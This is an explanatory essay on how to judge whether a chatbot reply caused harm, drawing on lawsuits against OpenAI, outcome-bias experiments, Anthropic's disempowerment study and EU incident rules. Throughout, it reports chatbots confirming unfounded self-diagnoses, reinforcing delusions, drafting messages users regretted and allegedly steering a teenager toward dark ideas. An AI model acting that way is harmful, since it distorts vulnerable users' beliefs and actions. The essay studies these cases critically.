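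One of the newer suits may rely heavily on chat transcripts. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical ideas. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in just three of his son's sessions. A word count can help show how a conversation developed, especially if the chatbot introduced the words, but showing that the conversation changed what he did requires further evidence.

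Several legal disputes could end these cases before anyone decides what caused the harm. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes, and strict product liability applies only to products. AI companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, or that a federal law shielding websites from liability for other people's content covers them. If a court requires plaintiffs to describe a feasible safer design, they may struggle because nobody programmed the chatbot's individual replies. Reruns could show how often a modified chatbot would have replied differently, but not how the user would have reacted.

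Rulings in two other chatbot cases did not decide causation either. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury decided what had caused the boy's death. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a later ruling that let a federal case against OpenAI proceed alongside a related one in state court. That ruling concerned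 the overlap between the two cases, not causation.

Some plaintiffs may not need to prove what caused any one person's harm. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite suicides, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples. But a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can generally win by showing that the company's statements were misleading, without proving that a particular user would otherwise have been unharmed.

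## Which verdicts on a single conversation can be justified?

A company or researcher who reviews a conversation can choose how much to claim about it, whereas a court has to find for one side or the other. "The chatbot gave a bad answer" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Does it depend on how the person fared? |
|---|---|---|
| The response was false, dangerous or against a rule | The transcript, the relevant facts and a standard | No |
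| The response was a bad choice, given what could be known at the time | Average effects of the response and its alternative on people with the same known characteristics, and a view of how much each outcome matters | No |
| The response probably caused the outcome | Rates of the outcome under both responses in a group the person belongs to, often combined with facts about the case | Yes |
| The response caused the outcome | A mechanism that leaves little room for other explanations, or a near-zero rate of the outcome without the response | Yes |

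A response can be bad in one of these senses but not in another. A chatbot that invents a restaurant has written something false even if nobody tries to go there. Advice to see a doctor can be good and still cause harm if the person catches an infection in the waiting room.

A reviewer can judge whether a reply broke a rule without comparing it with any other reply. But some descriptions of a reply imply a comparison. "Dangerous" might mean that the text includes something on a list, such as instructions for making a poison, or that it raises people's risk, which is a claim about average effects. Even "your cough can wait" is partly a claim about what would happen if the person sought care now instead. A reviewer can check that claim against medical guidance but can't observe what would have happened to this person had they made the other choice.

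### The same answer to two people

Suppose the woman in the cough example told the chatbot that she had been coughing for four weeks. The company's rules require the chatbot to recommend a doctor to anyone who has coughed for more than three weeks, but it gave her response A, that the cough could wait. A month later the cough was worse. In the trial, 30% of people like her got worse after A and 20% after response B, the advice to see a doctor this week.

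The log alone shows that the reply broke the company's rule, which would be true even if nobody had run a trial.

Whether A was also a bad choice depends partly on what B costs people in time and money. B lowers the risk of getting worse by 10 percentage points, so it was the better choice if its average cost is less than a tenth as bad as a worse cough. This judgment can use only what the chatbot could have known. In an earlier version of the example, A was better on average for people who lived near a crowded clinic. If the woman never mentioned where she lived, the overall rates apply, and A was still a bad choice even if investigators later find out that she lives near that clinic. (They might also ask whether the chatbot should have asked her.)

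Investigators can use everything they learn later to work out what caused her outcome. The trial alone puts the probability that A made her worse between one third and 1, so it doesn't justify saying that A probably did. If she lives near the quiet clinic, the probability is at least 0.8, so "probably" is justified as long as the verdict names that group.

Dropping "probably" takes much stronger evidence. Suppose she had an appointment for the next morning, canceled it, and wrote to her sister that the chatbot had told her the cough could wait. A hospital later finds a bacterial infection. Of people with this infection, 80% get worse without antibiotics and 1% get worse if they start them promptly. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the probability that the delay made her worse is at least 1 − 0.01/0.80, or about 0.99. If we are 95% sure that she would otherwise have kept the appointment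 and received antibiotics, the probability that A made her worse is at least about 0.94. Many people would then be willing to say that it did. Most of the remaining doubt is about the appointment, so further evidence about it would help most.

Now suppose a man described the same four-week cough, received the same answer and was well a month later. The reply broke the same rule, and it was an equally bad choice because the chatbot had the same information about him.

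A can't have made the man worse by the measure used in the trial, since he didn't get worse. But it probably didn't help him either. At most 20% of people would get worse under B but not under A, and 70% stay well after A, so the probability that he would have got worse under B is at most 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29.

Good outcomes are easy to find even for the worse of two responses. Of every 100 people who receive A, 70 stay well. A company could publish all 70 stories without mentioning that 80 would have stayed well with B.

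### Why good luck looks like good judgment

People often judge decisions by how they turn out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated this *outcome bias* in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 participants read about 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

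The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

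Another experiment used gambles, so the students could also learn the result of the option not taken. A man could choose either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and the students rated his choice from −30 to 30.

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
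| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

The last two rows show that an outcome that never happened can also bias people. Baron and Hershey point out that they could not have tested this with medical decisions, because people usually don't know how the other treatment would have turned out. The man didn't know how the gamble would turn out when he chose, so the result is irrelevant to the quality of his choice. For the same reason, an angel who could see both of a person's potential outcomes would know whether A harmed that person, but would have to ignore that knowledge when judging whether the chatbot chose well.

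In the last experiment, each of 111 students saw only one version of a story, and in some versions the better decision had the worse outcome. The students imagined a partner who chose a deck of cards for both of them, and they would each win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red card. Yet when the partner won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide for them again and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

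In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 out of 3 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was larger if the physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than if the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). The study clearly replicated the original result but tested only one of the original cases. It also had no version that left out the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

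Most people in the replication thought outcomes should count, unlike the students in 1988. Only 44 thought they should not, and even this group gave higher average ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

Taking outcomes into account is sometimes justified, and Baron and Hershey describe two good reasons. One is that the decision-maker may have known something that the judge doesn't, and a bad outcome makes it more likely that there were warning signs. The other is that outcomes help us estimate risks we don't yet know. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a response is equally likely to carry a 20% or a 30% risk. If one user gets worse, the probability that the risk is 30% rises from 50% to 60%. If the user stays well, it falls to about 47%. Once a large trial has established the risk, one more outcome barely changes the estimate.

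A complete log contains all the information the chatbot had in that conversation, so a reviewer who has the log learns little about the choice from the user's outcome. Reviewers can avoid the bias by grading replies before they learn what happened to the users. They should also include conversations that ended well, since in the cough example most of the people who received the worse response were fine.

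### What AI companies learn from transcripts

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to learn how often the chatbot *disempowers* people. In their terms, it does so when it makes people's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values or what the person did afterward, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could have such an effect.

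Claude models rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, from "none" to "severe". In Anthropic's example, a user with common symptoms fears having a rare disease. The potential for distorting beliefs is "none" if Claude replies that many conditions share these symptoms and advises seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats. Severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in about 2,100 for value judgments, and 1 in about 6,000 for actions.

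These ratings are verdicts about what a conversation contains. Confirming a self-diagnosis plausibly makes people worse off on average, but the study doesn't test this. Anthropic writes that it "cannot directly confirm harm" and suggests interviews with users and randomized trials as next steps. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

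Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in the conversations that the potential for disempowerment had become real, which they call *actualized* disempowerment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. For example, some users wrote "you've opened my eyes" and then acted on a conspiracy theory. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

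The strength of this evidence depends on the outcome in question. If someone sent Claude's draft word for word, Claude almost certainly caused that exact message, because hardly anyone would have written the same words alone. But if the partner then ended the relationship, the message may not have been the reason. Regret is weak evidence that it was, since people can regret a message that made no difference. The evidence about beliefs is weaker still, because most of the conversations with potential to distort beliefs involved users who were looking for confirmation, and some may already have been convinced.

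Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualized disempowerment are probably too low, because many people never return to tell the chatbot what happened. That is reasonable if the figures are meant to count conversations followed by a false belief or a regretted action. But the number of people Claude made worse off could still be lower than the figures, because some of the people in those conversations might have formed the same belief or taken the same action without it.

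Users' approval doesn't settle the matter either. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them also gave a thumbs-up more often than average, while those who had taken actions they regretted did so less often.

OpenAI also grades what ChatGPT writes against detailed guides to good and bad replies about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, as *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found that a new version of GPT-5 complied 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. A guide can also apply to a whole conversation, and OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult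 ones.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had decided by coin toss. So even a verdict about content can be uncertain if the standard leaves room for judgment.

The clinicians' ratings are also some evidence about which replies are better choices, because clinicians have seen how people in distress react. But none of these figures measures what happened to users. Halving the number of undesired replies might prevent many crises or very few, depending on how much those replies affect people.

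### What counts as an AI incident?

Public incident reporting usually begins with an outcome, and its definitions use causal language. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". Taken literally, "leads to" means that the system caused the harm, and "indirectly" only allows for intermediate steps. Someone would still have to show that the harm would not have happened otherwise.

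The OECD's public incident monitor works from news articles, which can rarely show this. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* collects articles from late December 2025, many of them about the same Wall Street Journal report. The monitor classifies this as an incident, with the AI-generated explanation that chatbots' replies "can reinforce users' delusions". But a chatbot that can reinforce delusions may not have done so in a particular case, and the person might have become ill anyway.

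The monitor's causal wording also varies for no apparent reason. Two Serbian outlets ran almost the same headline about psychiatrists increasingly linking psychosis with AI use. In the monitor's explanation for one article, medical professionals had "linked" chatbots to harm, while in its explanation for the other, chatbot use had "directly led to" harm. The OECD warns that the monitor's information doesn't represent its official views. Such an entry usually supports, at most, a verdict about what a chatbot wrote and a report that someone came to harm during or after using it.

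The EU's AI Act similarly defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including death, serious harm to someone's health and serious damage to property. But companies have to report incidents before they are sure of the cause. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days.

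The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines an incident as the cause of a harm if, without the incident, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The definition requires a verdict that the system caused the harm or probably did, but the duty to report can begin with a suspicion.

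This low threshold suits an early warning system, because authorities can't investigate incidents they never hear about. But it means that the number of reports doesn't measure how many people AI has harmed. Providers must also investigate, and they must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. This could preserve the version that investigators need for reruns.

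The phrase "in its concrete form" could also make causation too easy to establish. Under that wording, a chatbot that shaped only the content of someone's delusions would count as causing them, even if the person would have become just as ill anyway. The draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, so a chatbot that answers everyday questions about coughs may fall outside it. Providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk" have a separate reporting duty.

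*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a more cautious way to keep records. It defines a *digital adverse event* as an unintended negative outcome "temporally associated" with using a digital system, particularly a conversational AI. Examples include psychosis, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. The paper suggests classifying each event by the kind of problem, its severity, the user's vulnerability, the features of the system and the presumed mechanism. It avoids labels such as "AI-induced psychosis" because the available evidence doesn't support the causal claim.

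A record of this kind justifies none of the four verdicts. It establishes that something bad happened to someone who had been using a chatbot. Such records are useful for spotting patterns, and drug-safety centers also collect reports of events before anyone knows what caused them. But the counts are easy to misread, because even if the chatbot gave everyone with a cough the better response, 20 of every 100 would still get worse and could appear in the register.

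The register would be more useful if it also recorded which response each person received and how many people received each response. If the chatbot had chosen between A and B at random, researchers could then judge whether A was a bad choice and put limits on the probability that A caused any one outcome. The "presumed mechanism" category needs care, because readers can later mistake a guess entered there for a finding.

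### Can a company be at fault if nobody can prove whom it harmed?

Caution about causes can seem to let developers escape blame, because a company can answer every complaint by saying that the person might have gotten worse anyway. If 1,000 people receive A and 300 of them get worse, the trial's rates imply that A harmed at least 100 of the 300. Yet the company could truthfully tell each of the 300 that the trial doesn't show that A probably harmed them.

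Denials need evidence too, because "Our chatbot didn't cause this" is also a claim about the missing outcome. The trial doesn't support that claim in the woman's case, since the probability that A made her worse is at least one third. The company can say that the cause is unproven, but it can't claim to have been cleared.

Another reply is that people can judge fault without deciding whether a response harmed any particular person. The company broke its own rule when it told people with four-week coughs to wait. If it kept sending A after the trial had shown that B was better, it also made a bad choice. A regulator could penalize the company for either fault without identifying the users it harmed, and the penalty could cover its conduct toward the 700 people who stayed well. The penalty could also reflect the average effect of 100 extra cases per 1,000 people.

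This works well when there is a clear rule and a good trial, but companies have a lot of control over both. A company that writes its own guides can write weak ones, and a company that never measures its chatbot's effects can say that nobody knew B was better. So "what could be known" has to include what the company could reasonably have found out. Otherwise, the company would benefit from not investigating.

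Outsiders also can't see a company's internal test results. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are more useful for judging a decision when the decision-maker has private information and a motive to hide it. They add that punishing people more when the consequences are worse can make sense, because the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. A death after a long conversation is therefore a good reason to demand the company's records, even though it doesn't prove the company did anything wrong.

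A penalty based on the average effect also counts only the net harm. If A harmed 300 people and protected 200, the company would pay for only 100 of the 300 people it harmed, as if protecting some users made up for harming others.

Finally, a finding of fault doesn't determine who should be compensated. A regulator could fine the company for every answer that broke the rule, and the woman with the cough could still lose her case. Paying everyone who got worse after A would include her, but up to 200 of every 300 people paid would have gotten worse anyway.
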